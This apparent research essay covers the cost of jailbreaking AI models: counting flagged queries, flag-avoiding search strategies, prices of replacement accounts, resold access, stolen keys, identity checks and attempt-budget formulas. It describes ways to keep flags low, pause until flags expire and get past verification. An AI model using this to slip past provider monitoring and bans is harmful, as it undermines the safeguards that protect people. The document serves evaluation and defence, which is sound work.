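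The 2025 monitor keeps only up to 30 prompts per user, but it selects alarming ones, which may include questions about drugs, violence or illness that the person would least like a stranger to read. TwinGate needs no names or account numbers, but it keeps embeddings of everyone's requests. The 2026 monitor's reviewing model reads suspicious conversations from other customers when it decides whether to answer a request, so it needs the text of those conversations, even though embeddings are enough to find related ones.

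Anthropic gives business customers a reason to accept storage beyond the need to compare requests over time. Some misuse involves credentials stolen from businesses, which is hard to detect without seeing normal traffic.

Rules for storing data can reduce the risk. Anthropic logs each time a person accesses the data, and reviewers can't alter or suppress the log. But it may keep flagged data beyond the usual 30 days, which makes false alarms a privacy problem as well. In the ten-million-account example, about 99% of the accounts whose data the provider kept longer would belong to honest people.

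Anthropic's compromise with business customers lets them hold the monitoring data themselves. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, this can reduce the number of outside companies they have to trust, although it doesn't settle every data-protection question.

Keeping each business's data separate may limit what a detector can find. A system with access to only one business's data can count flags on that business's accounts and look for a task that someone has split between those accounts. It can't detect that a customer of another business is trying variants of the same jailbreak unless both businesses let the provider compare at least some of their stored data.

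## Counting flagged queries apart from total queries

A provider that keeps none of its customers' text can still count how often a safeguard flags each account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that any system built to catch harmful content probably does something like this. Research on image attacks had mostly reported the total number of queries, which doesn't show how many were flagged, and flagged queries are the most likely to get the attacker's account banned.

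Their example is someone trying to get a pornographic picture past a social network's filter. Uploading ordinary pictures costs almost nothing, but each picture the filter catches brings the account closer to suspension. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where c₀ is the base cost of any query, such as fees and time lost to rate limits, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and a flag costs a dollar. An attack with 1,000 queries and 10 flags would cost $11, while one with 100 queries and 80 flags would cost about $80.

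A flag counts whether or not it is correct, and a pornographic picture that gets through is unflagged.

### Why image attacks set off so many flags

Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated each picture's true class as the forbidden one. At least half of the queries in every attack were flagged. For HSJA, 953 of 1,752 queries were flagged (54%), and for the Boundary Attack, 3,843 of 4,555 (84%). For RayS, which searches by changing rectangular blocks of the picture, 244 of 328 were flagged (74%), although its test measured the size of the change differently.

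The attacks set off so many flags because they work close to the decision boundary. If an attacker samples random points around a picture on the boundary, about half will fall on the forbidden side and be flagged. Many attacks also find the boundary by binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining interval each time, and about half of those queries are flagged too.

Among attacks tested under the same measure, those that used fewer queries also triggered fewer flags, so ranking them by flagged queries instead of total queries would have given the same order. The order changes once someone designs an attack to avoid flags.

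### The egg-dropping search

In a well-known puzzle, you have to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With plenty of eggs, you can use binary search, but with only one you have to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time, because you can't test anything else once it breaks.

Flagged queries can get an attacker banned, so the attacker needs to limit them. Suppose the attacker has a harmless picture that passes the filter and blends it with the forbidden picture in steps of 1%. The filter passes blends containing up to 64% of the forbidden picture and flags those containing 65% or more, but the attacker doesn't know this threshold.

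| Search | Blends tested, in order (%) | Queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 50, 75, 62, 68, 65, 63, 64 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-stage | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, then 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 | 12 | 2 |
| One step at a time | 1, 2, 3 and so on to 65 | 65 | 1 |

For N possible positions, the one-step search takes up to N queries and triggers at most one flag. The two-stage search takes at most about 2√N queries and triggers at most two flags. An attack may repeat this search hundreds of times, so avoiding one or two flags each time could avoid hundreds in total.

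Some attacks don't need to find the exact boundary. RayS only has to check whether a new direction is better than the last one, so Debenedetti and colleagues let it stop once it found a clear improvement, often without any flagged queries.

This works much better for some attacks than others. The table compares the original attacks with versions designed to reduce flags. The figures for the new versions are approximate because they are the original counts multiplied by the changes the researchers report.

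| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS, original | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, fewer flags | 103 | 287 |
| HSJA, original | 953 | 799 |
| HSJA, fewer flags | 611 | 1,130,000 |

RayS needs about 1.4 extra unflagged queries for each flag it avoids, which is worthwhile if flags can close accounts. HSJA needs about 3,300. It spends most of its queries estimating the gradient, and reducing its flags required replacing that step with a method that measures many distances to the boundary, each with its own long search.

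A version of RayS with the two-stage search reduced both counts, to about 138 flagged and 77 unflagged queries, so an attacker would be better off using it no matter how heavily flagged queries are penalized.

### A commercial filter and the seven-strike rule

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial filter for adult images, using 200 pictures. The filter scored each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. To reach the same typical size of change, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the new version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The new version therefore used 38% more queries in total but drew fewer than half as many flags.

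The company sells its filter to businesses that want to check pictures, so it had no reason to punish anyone for submitting adult ones. To estimate how many accounts each attack would use up on a platform that does penalize violations, the researchers used Facebook's published rules, under which an account faced restrictions after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the new attack would use up 12 accounts (79 ÷ 7, rounded up) and the original attack would use up 25.

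However, a seventh violation on Facebook only stopped the user from posting for a day. A tenth brought a 30-day restriction, and further violations could lead to termination. If an attacker abandoned each account after ten flags, the new version would need 8 accounts and the other attack 18. That is still fewer than half as many, so the comparison between the attacks is more reliable than either total.

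Seventy-nine flags may also be enough to alert the provider. Eykholt and colleagues compare this kind of monitoring to a login page that locks the account and raises an alert after a limited number of wrong passwords. Login pages usually set that limit well below 79.

### How much more a flag costs

Debenedetti and colleagues make what they call an educated guess that a flagged query counts against an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. Facebook allowed 1,000 photos in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues take to mean five to ten.

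These numbers do not easily yield the upper end of that range. At 2,400 posts a day and five to ten violations per account, an attacker could make 240 to 480 unflagged posts per violation in a day. Reaching 1,000 per violation would take about two to four days, and reaching 10,000 three to six weeks. The researchers assume that an attack should last no more than a few days.

The limits also show only how much a platform lets people post, and a platform may still notice hundreds of nearly identical pictures. The one-step search would be easy for a stateful detector to catch, but Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of defence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes another check that flags accounts sending many queries close to the decision boundary. Under either defence, queries that pass the filter could still get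 the attacker's account banned.

Treating every flag as an equal loss to the attacker is a simplification. Under a seven-strike rule, an account is banned only at the seventh flag, and the first six carry no penalty. Counting each flag as a seventh of an account is reasonable for an attack that uses up dozens of accounts, but it would overstate the loss for one that succeeds after three flags.

### Unflagged queries aren't free

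Two years later, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that the attacks designed to avoid flags treat unflagged queries as if they used no resources. They estimate that the HSJA version, for example, makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), with an account lost after ten violations, the 100 flags would use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts per account, the million unflagged queries would use up about 400 accounts.

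This assumes that the attacker opens a new account whenever the old one reaches its daily limit, but they could wait until the next day instead. Ten accounts running in parallel could make a million posts in about 42 days, so the attacker needs some mixture of accounts and time. The million may also be too high. The 2023 results in the table above imply about 185,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, which would use up 77 accounts under the same assumption. The objection still holds, because 77 is far more than 10.

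Salmani and colleagues propose a search that works for any relative weight of flagged and unflagged queries. An unflagged query counts as 1 and a flagged query counts as c*. At each step, the attacker tests the point 1/(c* + 1) of the way along the remaining interval, measured from the end that passes the filter. When c* = 9, that point is a tenth of the way along.

If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the query has a one in ten chance of being flagged, which counts as 9, and a nine in ten chance of passing, which counts as 1. Each outcome therefore adds 0.9 to the expected total. The method becomes binary search when c* is 1 and the one-step search when c* is very large.

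In the earlier example, with c* = 9, the attacker would test 10, 19, 28, 36, 43, 49, 55, 60, 64, 68 and 65. This takes 11 queries, two of them flagged, for a total cost of 27. The table gives the cost of each search at three ratios.

| Search | c* = 1 | c* = 9 | c* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 7 | 31 | 301 |
| Two-stage | 12 | 28 | 208 |
| One step at a time | 65 | 73 | 163 |
| Salmani and colleagues' search | 7 | 27 | 163 |

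The exact costs depend on where the boundary is. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures with c* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new method.

The paper also describes a way to estimate the gradient with fewer flagged queries. The attacker moves the centre of the random samples slightly into the region that passes the filter, and gives the flagged samples more weight to compensate. When a flagged query counted 100 or 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, this change alone made the alterations to the pictures 27% to 50% smaller for the same weighted query total in the paper's main results. With both changes, the paper's attacks also beat the 2023 version of HSJA when only flagged queries counted.

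Both changes need a value for c*, which a real attacker would have to guess. This is a good reason to publish the two counts separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend. Anyone can then weight the counts to fit a service with different rules, whereas a single combined score depends on the ratio its inventors chose.

### Both counts in a jailbreak test

Salmani and colleagues suggest that their search could improve jailbreak attacks, but acknowledge that text makes this difficult. A picture can be 64% of the way from harmless to forbidden, but prompts have no reliable equivalent. Unflagged queries also cost more with a language model than with an image classifier. A million image classifier queries would cost $1,000 to $1,500 at the prices Feng and colleagues assumed, while a million chatbot queries at ten cents each would cost $100,000. An attacker would rarely want to send thousands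 of extra prompts to avoid one flag.

Both counts are still useful for jailbreaks, and some researchers have reported them. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, on OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo. PAIR used an average of 140.4 queries per harmful request, 27.4 of which were flagged. If each account were banned after ten flags, an attacker would lose more than two accounts per request on average. The researchers also counted queries sent while preparing an attack, which an evaluator could easily miss.

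The flags came from running Prompt Guard, a small classifier made by Meta, on the prompts themselves. The figure doesn't show how many of those prompts OpenAI's own safeguards would have flagged.

Most recent measures of attack cost don't separate the two kinds of query. He and colleagues' budget charges the same for every call. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce an attack's score for each extra call, on the grounds that every call gives the provider another chance to notice. A success scores

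1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. A failure scores zero.

The idea is sensible, but the formula poorly measures the risk of losing an account. A success loses at most a fifth of its value, however many flags came before it. Flags from failed requests don't affect the score, though they may be most of the flags. PAIR's success rate fell from 60% to 48% on one small model, Zephyr, and also by exactly a fifth on the other two models. The formula penalized every successful PAIR run as if it had used the full number of calls, so it couldn't distinguish a quick success from a slow one.

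Menon and Cheng also apply the discount to GCG, an attack that people normally run on a private copy of a model, where no provider can flag the queries.

Flag counts matter most for attacks that look unstoppable when each request is tested separately. In 2026, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) published an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which beat safeguard classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It was hard to stop in any single exchange, but its main weakness is that it "incurs many flags" while the attacker is developing it, which a success rate alone would not show.

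An evaluator should report total queries and flagged queries for the whole run, including preparation and failed requests. Averages per successful request are also useful, but they should include flags from failed requests, because those flags count against the attacker too.

### What counts as a flag

Deciding what to count as a flagged query is easy for an image filter, which gives one answer, but harder for a chatbot, which has several safeguards that act at different times. Anthropic lists classifiers, the model's own safety training, access controls and offline monitoring as separate layers. An attacker's prompt can get past one layer and be caught by another.

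| What happens | Does the attacker get the answer? | Can an outside tester see it? | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | No | Yes | As a refusal, separately from flags, unless the provider confirms that it counts towards enforcement |
| A classifier blocks the exchange | No, or only part of it | Usually | As a flag |
| A classifier marks the exchange but lets it through | Yes | No | As a flag, using the provider's records |
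| A reviewer or automated system marks it in the logs later | Yes | No, unless a warning or ban follows | As a flag, with the date of the review |

Refusals are the hardest to classify. A model that declines a request has treated it as disallowed, but the provider's only record of this may be the text of the reply. The major providers don't disclose whether refusals count against an account, so an outside evaluator should report them separately.

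The last two rows differ from the image case because a jailbreak can succeed and still be flagged, whereas an adversarial image that fools the filter is unflagged by definition. An attacker who gets the forbidden answer may still lose the account an hour or a week later. Evaluators should count such a query as both a success and a flag, and record when the flag came.

The definition of a flagged query can change the result several-fold. Suppose a test sends 1,000 queries. The model declines 500, a classifier blocks another 120, and a later review marks 10 of the remaining 380. An outside tester who counts only blocks would report 120 flags. The provider would record 130, or 630 if refusals count. If each account is banned after ten flags, the attacker would lose 12, 13 or 63 accounts. An outside tester who can't find out which definition applies should report a range of 120 to 620 and say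 that later reviews could add more.

Each query should count as at most one flag, even if a classifier and a reviewer both mark it, unless the provider has a different rule.

Flag counts also depend on how cautious the provider has made its classifiers. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than its other models, so its classifiers block more harmless requests close to the forbidden area. The same prompts could therefore trigger more flags on Fable 5 than on another Claude model. An attacker who starts with borderline questions to see what gets through would be especially likely to trigger these extra flags, and so would an honest researcher in the same field.

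## Estimating what a replacement account costs

An attacker who loses 13 accounts to flagged queries has a serious problem if each replacement costs $1,000, and almost none if each costs 50 cents. Security researchers use the term Sybil accounts for many accounts that one person or group controls under different names. The cost of returning after a ban has six parts:

- **s**: passing sign-up checks, such as a phone or identity check
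- **p**: arranging a way to pay
- **w**: waiting until the new account is usable
- **q**: the chance that the provider links the new account to the old one and closes it before it is any use
- **l**: lost standing, such as higher limits or special permissions
- **e**: legal exposure, meaning the chance of a lawsuit or prosecution multiplied by the loss it would cause

If every new account has the same independent chance of early closure, the attacker needs 1/(1 − q) accounts on average to get one that lasts. So

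cost of return = (s + p + w) / (1 − q) + l + e.

Suppose the first three parts cost $10 in total and the last two cost nothing. A working replacement then costs $20 if the provider catches half of new accounts early, and $100 if it catches 90%. The formula doesn't apply when the provider can recognise the person, because every further attempt under the same identity will fail.

### What sellers charge

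The best price data covers phone verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past text-message verification on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

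The university's announcement gives no price for an AI provider. But vendors use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so passing the phone check for an AI account probably costs about as much as it does on other platforms.

Some of these purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the average American price, each success would cost about $1.24 with the first vendor and $0.29 with the second, if buyers also pay for failures. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because many platforms now block virtual ones.

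Accounts with a better reputation cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a shop advertising "high trust" Google Ads accounts for £5 to €300. These are asking prices for advertising accounts, so they are only a loose guide to what a trusted AI account would cost.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest documented case at an AI company involves distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

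The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but some accounts had far more. Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, so even 999 accounts would have averaged more than 3,400 each. A jailbreaker's account might not last nearly as long, because many distillation prompts look harmless individually. The case is better evidence about the supply of accounts, since buyers with enough money could get thousands and individual bans didn't stop them.

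### Buying access without an account

The resale market also serves individuals. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", services that forward customers' requests to Claude through accounts the seller controls, for as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. Most of the customers Qian describes are ordinary developers, students and hobbyists in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found that one resale service had nearly 900 active users.

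A ban may cost nothing for customers who buy access through a seller's shared account. The seller moves the customer to another account and spreads the expense of the lost one over everyone's bills. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours. If the attacker's requests get a shared account banned, other customers using it may also lose access.

However, an attacker who buys cheap access could pay for a strong model and get a weak one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (connections advertised as particular models) from three resale services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from the way it answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, the supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the real one. Failing the fingerprint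 test is strong evidence of substitution but not proof, and the test didn't cover Claude.

Evaluators who buy access this way have the same problem, since they may be jailbreaking a different model from the one they name in their results. Four of the 17 resale services that Zhang and colleagues identified have already closed. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* adds that providers may suddenly cut off the accounts behind a service, and that sellers have an incentive to collect their customers' prompts. Someone planning a serious crime might weigh that last risk as well as the price.

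### Stolen keys and legal action

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need to open an account either. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. They then altered what the services would do and resold access, along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other prohibited content.

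A stolen key comes with the victim's payment arrangements and standing with the provider, so the thief avoids most of the costs in the formula. If the provider disables the key, the paying customer loses service and the thief needs another key. Microsoft doesn't say what the keys sold for.

The case is also the clearest evidence of legal risk. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got a court order allowing it to seize a website the group relied on. Two months later it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft had discovered the misuse in late July, more than four months before it sued.

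Microsoft says the action had a "powerful deterrent impact", citing messages in which members speculated about the case and blamed one another. Those messages are good evidence that people were worried, but they don't show how many stopped. Microsoft also described the four as the main developers of the tools. Someone who only tries jailbreaks on their own account probably faces a much smaller legal risk.

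### Phone and identity checks

OpenAI asks for a mobile number before a customer creates their first API key, and sometimes before they use its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says ChatGPT doesn't generally require one. The company refuses landlines and internet-based numbers, which pushes attackers towards more expensive SIM cards. A number can verify at most three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, so an attacker could replace an API account twice before needing another number, unless OpenAI linked the accounts first.

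Identity checks are harder to repeat. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a physical government ID and may also ask for a live selfie. It does this for "a few use cases" and as part of routine integrity checks, so many customers are never asked. Organisations must also provide a legal name, address and registration number.

OpenAI appears to have tightened its verification rule since 2025. At first, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and mentions no waiting period. A banned attacker who might once have needed to wait three months would now need somebody else's identity.

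Other people's identities are also for sale. Qian describes agents who recruit people in lower-income countries to complete identity checks in person, though this account rests partly on informal conversations. As a precedent, Qian cites a black market where iris scans sold for under $30. The scans were for Worldcoin, a project that uses them to establish that each user is a different person. The person who passes the check may also bear the legal consequences, which can reduce the attacker's legal risk.

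### Trusted-access programmes

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users help that the ordinary service blocks. It lets the provider keep stricter safeguards for everyone else, and gives members more to lose from a ban.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. The default model had the normal safeguards. Vetted defenders met fewer refusals on work such as malware analysis, and a smaller group could use a more permissive model for authorised attacks on test systems. OpenAI still blocked vetted defenders' requests for malicious activity, such as stealing passwords.

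Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of professional security testing, staff background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
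| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, in-depth review with the US government | None |

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can't easily return to the Red Team tier under a new name, because Anthropic requires the firm's business registration to be at least a year old and asks for two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. An individual who lost Defense Access might regain it in two days with only another identity and a believable description of their work.

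Anthropic's rules for Defense Access members also make stolen keys less useful. Members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a key left in public code a month ago would no longer work. From December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys at all.

Biology programmes add legal obligations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, which must name someone responsible for insider threats, report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and agree to cover third parties' claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of life sciences models, to approved organisations and academic labs at American universities.

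### A separate service for biology

An AI safety researcher proposed a stricter version of this arrangement when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. The provider would remove biology data from the training of its main model, then offer a second model with that knowledge to customers who verified their identity, for example with a passport. It might charge five times as much for the second model, partly to pay for monitoring. Experts would read the most suspicious queries. The provider would permanently ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

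The proposal doesn't need a very accurate monitor. If an attacker needs 100 queries and the monitor catches each one with a 5% chance, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

But that calculation assumes that the first ban ends the attack. An attacker who could return after every ban would expect to lose about five accounts over the 100 queries, which would cost $5 at a dollar each. With the passport check, they would also need about five borrowed identities and could face five investigations.

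The proposal also depends on the assumption that causing serious harm takes many queries. If ten were enough, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to about 40%. One reader objected that future systems might be capable enough to make even a handful of answers dangerous. Another argued that honest biology students would choose a competitor that was less likely to ban them, which would give providers a commercial reason to be lenient.

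Like the proposed service, GPT-Rosalind is separate and open only to vetted users. But OpenAI's biology programme gives vetted organisations access to its mainline models, so OpenAI has evidently not removed biology from them. It relies on safeguards to withhold the dangerous parts from everyone else.

### Who is excluded, and what the checks achieve

Independent security testers can't get Anthropic's two higher tiers, however skilled they are. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access.

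Simple checks exclude people too. *Paid ChatGPT Plus user blocked from Codex by mandatory phone verification*, a customer complaint, says the phone check had no option for China's country code, so the customer would have to get a foreign SIM card or pay a verification service. A check that honest customers can't pass may therefore send them to the sellers it was meant to defeat.

Neither company's programme documents report how much misuse the checks have prevented, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Phone verification cost about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia, which suggests that strict SIM card rules can raise prices. But Anthropic began asking selected users for ID in April 2026, and in August ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* quoted a seller still offering Claude at 5% to 15% of the official price. If identity checks had made working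 accounts scarce, resold access should have become more expensive. However, the checks covered only some users, and some of the cheap access may not have been to Claude.

Linking accounts could raise the cost further. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Monitors that compare the content of requests across accounts could catch other linked accounts. But Moonshot used a mix of account types, which made its operation harder to recognise, and the reseller with 20,000 accounts mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

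### Attackers who go elsewhere

A banned attacker can also leave. They might open an account with another provider or download an open-weight model. Let C be the cost of returning, and let G be the value to the attacker of the gap between the model they lost and the best alternative. Then

loss from a ban = the smaller of C and G.

If a new account costs $60 but an attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses only $20 worth of useful help, the ban costs them $20. If the open-weight model is just as good for their purpose, the ban costs them nothing, however expensive accounts are. Brown and colleagues' measure of uplift uses the same reasoning.

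In December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. For tasks that open-weight models already do well, G is close to zero. For tasks that need a frontier model, a ban can delay an attacker until open-weight models catch up, which probably won't take years. The gap between commercial providers is often smaller, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier. An attacker who switches may have to adapt their jailbreak to different safeguards, which adds to G.

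The gap is wider for capabilities that providers restrict. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In September, OpenAI also decided to limit access to its Astra model's advanced cyber features (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). Someone who loses vetted access to such features has far fewer alternatives than someone who loses an ordinary chatbot account.

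Some bans may also carry over to other companies. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI companies and cloud providers, but it doesn't say that it shares the identities of people it bans for jailbreaking.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are for an attacker who wants one working replacement account with the same major provider. They leave out legal exposure, because one lawsuit isn't enough to estimate its probability.

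| Estimate | Cost | Type of account | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 | Ordinary account with a phone check | Average American verification price of $0.26, with 21% of attempts succeeding |
| Middle | $60 | Account that must pass an identity check | $30 for a borrowed identity, with half of new accounts closed early |
| High | $20,000 and at least a year | Red Team Access for a new, small firm | Two certified testers at $1,000 a day each for ten working days, plus the minimum age of the business |

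The low estimate is the best supported, although it comes from other kinds of platforms. It could still be too high for a ChatGPT account that needs no phone number or for someone who buys resold access.

The middle estimate is much less certain. The $30 comes from a different identity system, and the 50% closure rate is an assumption. At a closure rate of 90%, the cost would be $300. Both estimates are within the range that DomainTools found for trusted advertising accounts, but that range is so wide that it is weak evidence for either.

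The high estimate depends on an assumed daily rate, and it covers the testers' time only for the two weeks in which Anthropic aims to complete a review. Anthropic's rules set the year's wait, which may deter an attacker more than the expense. An attacker who took over an approved firm's account would avoid both the wait and the expense, at least until the firm or Anthropic noticed.

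## Calculating an attempt budget when failures can close the account

If each replacement account costs $60, an attacker who goes through ten accounts spends $600, and one who needs two spends $120. The number needed depends on how often a try works, how often the provider flags a failure, and how many flags close an account. An evaluator can use these three figures to turn a success rate into an attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker can afford.

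### From free tries to a flag limit

If every try has the same independent chance p of success and failures carry no penalty, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, this gives 63% for 100 tries and over 99% for 500.

Now suppose the provider flags each failure with probability d and closes the account at the m-th flag. The chance of a success before the ban follows in three steps:

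1. Each try is a success (probability p), a flagged failure (probability (1 − p)d), or an unflagged failure, which changes nothing.
2. Leaving out the unflagged failures, the chance that the next event is a success rather than a flag is s = p / (p + (1 − p)d).
3. The account closes without a success only if the first m of these events are all flags, which has probability (1 − s)^m.

So

success before the ban = 1 − (1 − s)^m

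expected accounts = 1 / (1 − (1 − s)^m),

assuming the attacker opens a new account after every ban and keeps going until a try works.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and the provider closes an account at its fifth flag (m = 5), the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many failures are flagged. If the provider flags half of them, the chance of succeeding before the next flag, s, is about 2%. The attacker then has a 9.5% chance of success on each account and needs about 10.5 accounts on average. If the provider flags only 5% of failures, s rises to 17%, the chance per account is 60%, and the attacker needs about 1.7 accounts on average.

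The attacker needs 100 tries on average in both cases, because bans only spread the tries over more accounts. An account that never succeeds lasts m/d tries on average, which is 10 tries at d = 50% and 100 at d = 5%. Assuming that every account gets exactly m/d tries approximates its chance of succeeding before it closes well. The estimates are 9.6% at d = 50% and 63% at d = 5%, both slightly too high because some accounts close early.

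### Adding money and time

If each query costs c and each account costs a, then

expected cost = c/p + a × expected accounts.

This also gives the dollar cost of a flag, which Debenedetti and colleagues left unspecified in their cost formula. If a $60 account closes at the fifth flag, each flag costs the attacker about $12.

The table shows what $100 buys at ten cents a query, using the low and middle account prices estimated earlier.

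| Failures flagged | $1 accounts | $60 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 accounts, 500 tries, 99% chance of success | 1 account, 10 tries, 9.5% |
| 5% | 9 accounts, 900 tries, over 99% | 1 account, 100 tries, 60% |

If accounts cost $1 each, the attacker will almost certainly succeed even if the provider flags half of the failures. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, considers account bans weak for now, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. These figures support that view for ordinary accounts.

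At ten a minute, 100 tries take ten minutes. But if each replacement account took two days to set up, an attacker opening them one at a time would wait about 19 days. Opening ten accounts in advance would avoid the wait, but also give the provider ten new accounts to link.

Flags that expire help a patient attacker. Suppose flags lapse after 30 days and the attacker knows that the fifth one closes the account. They could stop at four flags, wait a month and start again. With half of failures flagged, that allows about eight tries a month, so 100 tries would take about a year without losing the account.

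### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from p = 1%, d = 50%, m = 5, a $60 account and ten cents a query.

| Change | Success per account | Expected accounts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 10.5 | $640 |
| p = 0.1% | 1.0% | 100.5 | $6,130 |
| p = 10% | 63% | 1.6 | $96 |
| d = 5% | 60% | 1.7 | $110 |
| d = 100% | 4.9% | 20.4 | $1,230 |
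| m = 1 | 2.0% | 50.5 | $3,040 |
| m = 50 | 63% | 1.6 | $105 |
| Account costs $1 | 9.5% | 10.5 | $21 |
| Account costs $20,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 | $210,000 |

The success rate and the account price matter most, because both can vary by a factor of thousands. Detection has less room to improve. If a provider already flags half of all failures, flagging the rest can at most double the number of accounts an attacker needs.

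Lowering m, the number of flags that triggers a ban, is more powerful but gets more honest customers banned. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 queries and one query in 2,000 is falsely flagged, the overall rate Cunningham and colleagues measured in real traffic. If the flags are independent, the customer has a 39% chance of being banned when m is 1 and about a 0.02% chance when m is 5.

An evaluator can estimate p from published results. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the attack success rate to get the average budget needed for one success. If the budget is counted in calls, p is the inverse of that figure. The calculation below is for He and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o, assuming that half of failures are flagged and the fifth flag triggers a ban.

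| Attack | Calls per success | p | Expected accounts for one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 118 | 0.8% | 12.3 |
| TAP | 32 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.9 | 26% | 1.1 |

The estimate of p can depend as much on the grader as on the attack. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two automated graders score the same responses from a small open-weight model. One counted 4.4% of them as jailbreaks and the other 0.3%. Under the same ban rule, an attacker would need about 3 accounts at the first rate and 34 at the second. A human check found that only 14% of the responses the first grader counted as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

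### Some requests are much harder than others

The formulas assume that every request has the same p. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the free-tries formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty, and the history of Best-of-N shows how inaccurate it can be.

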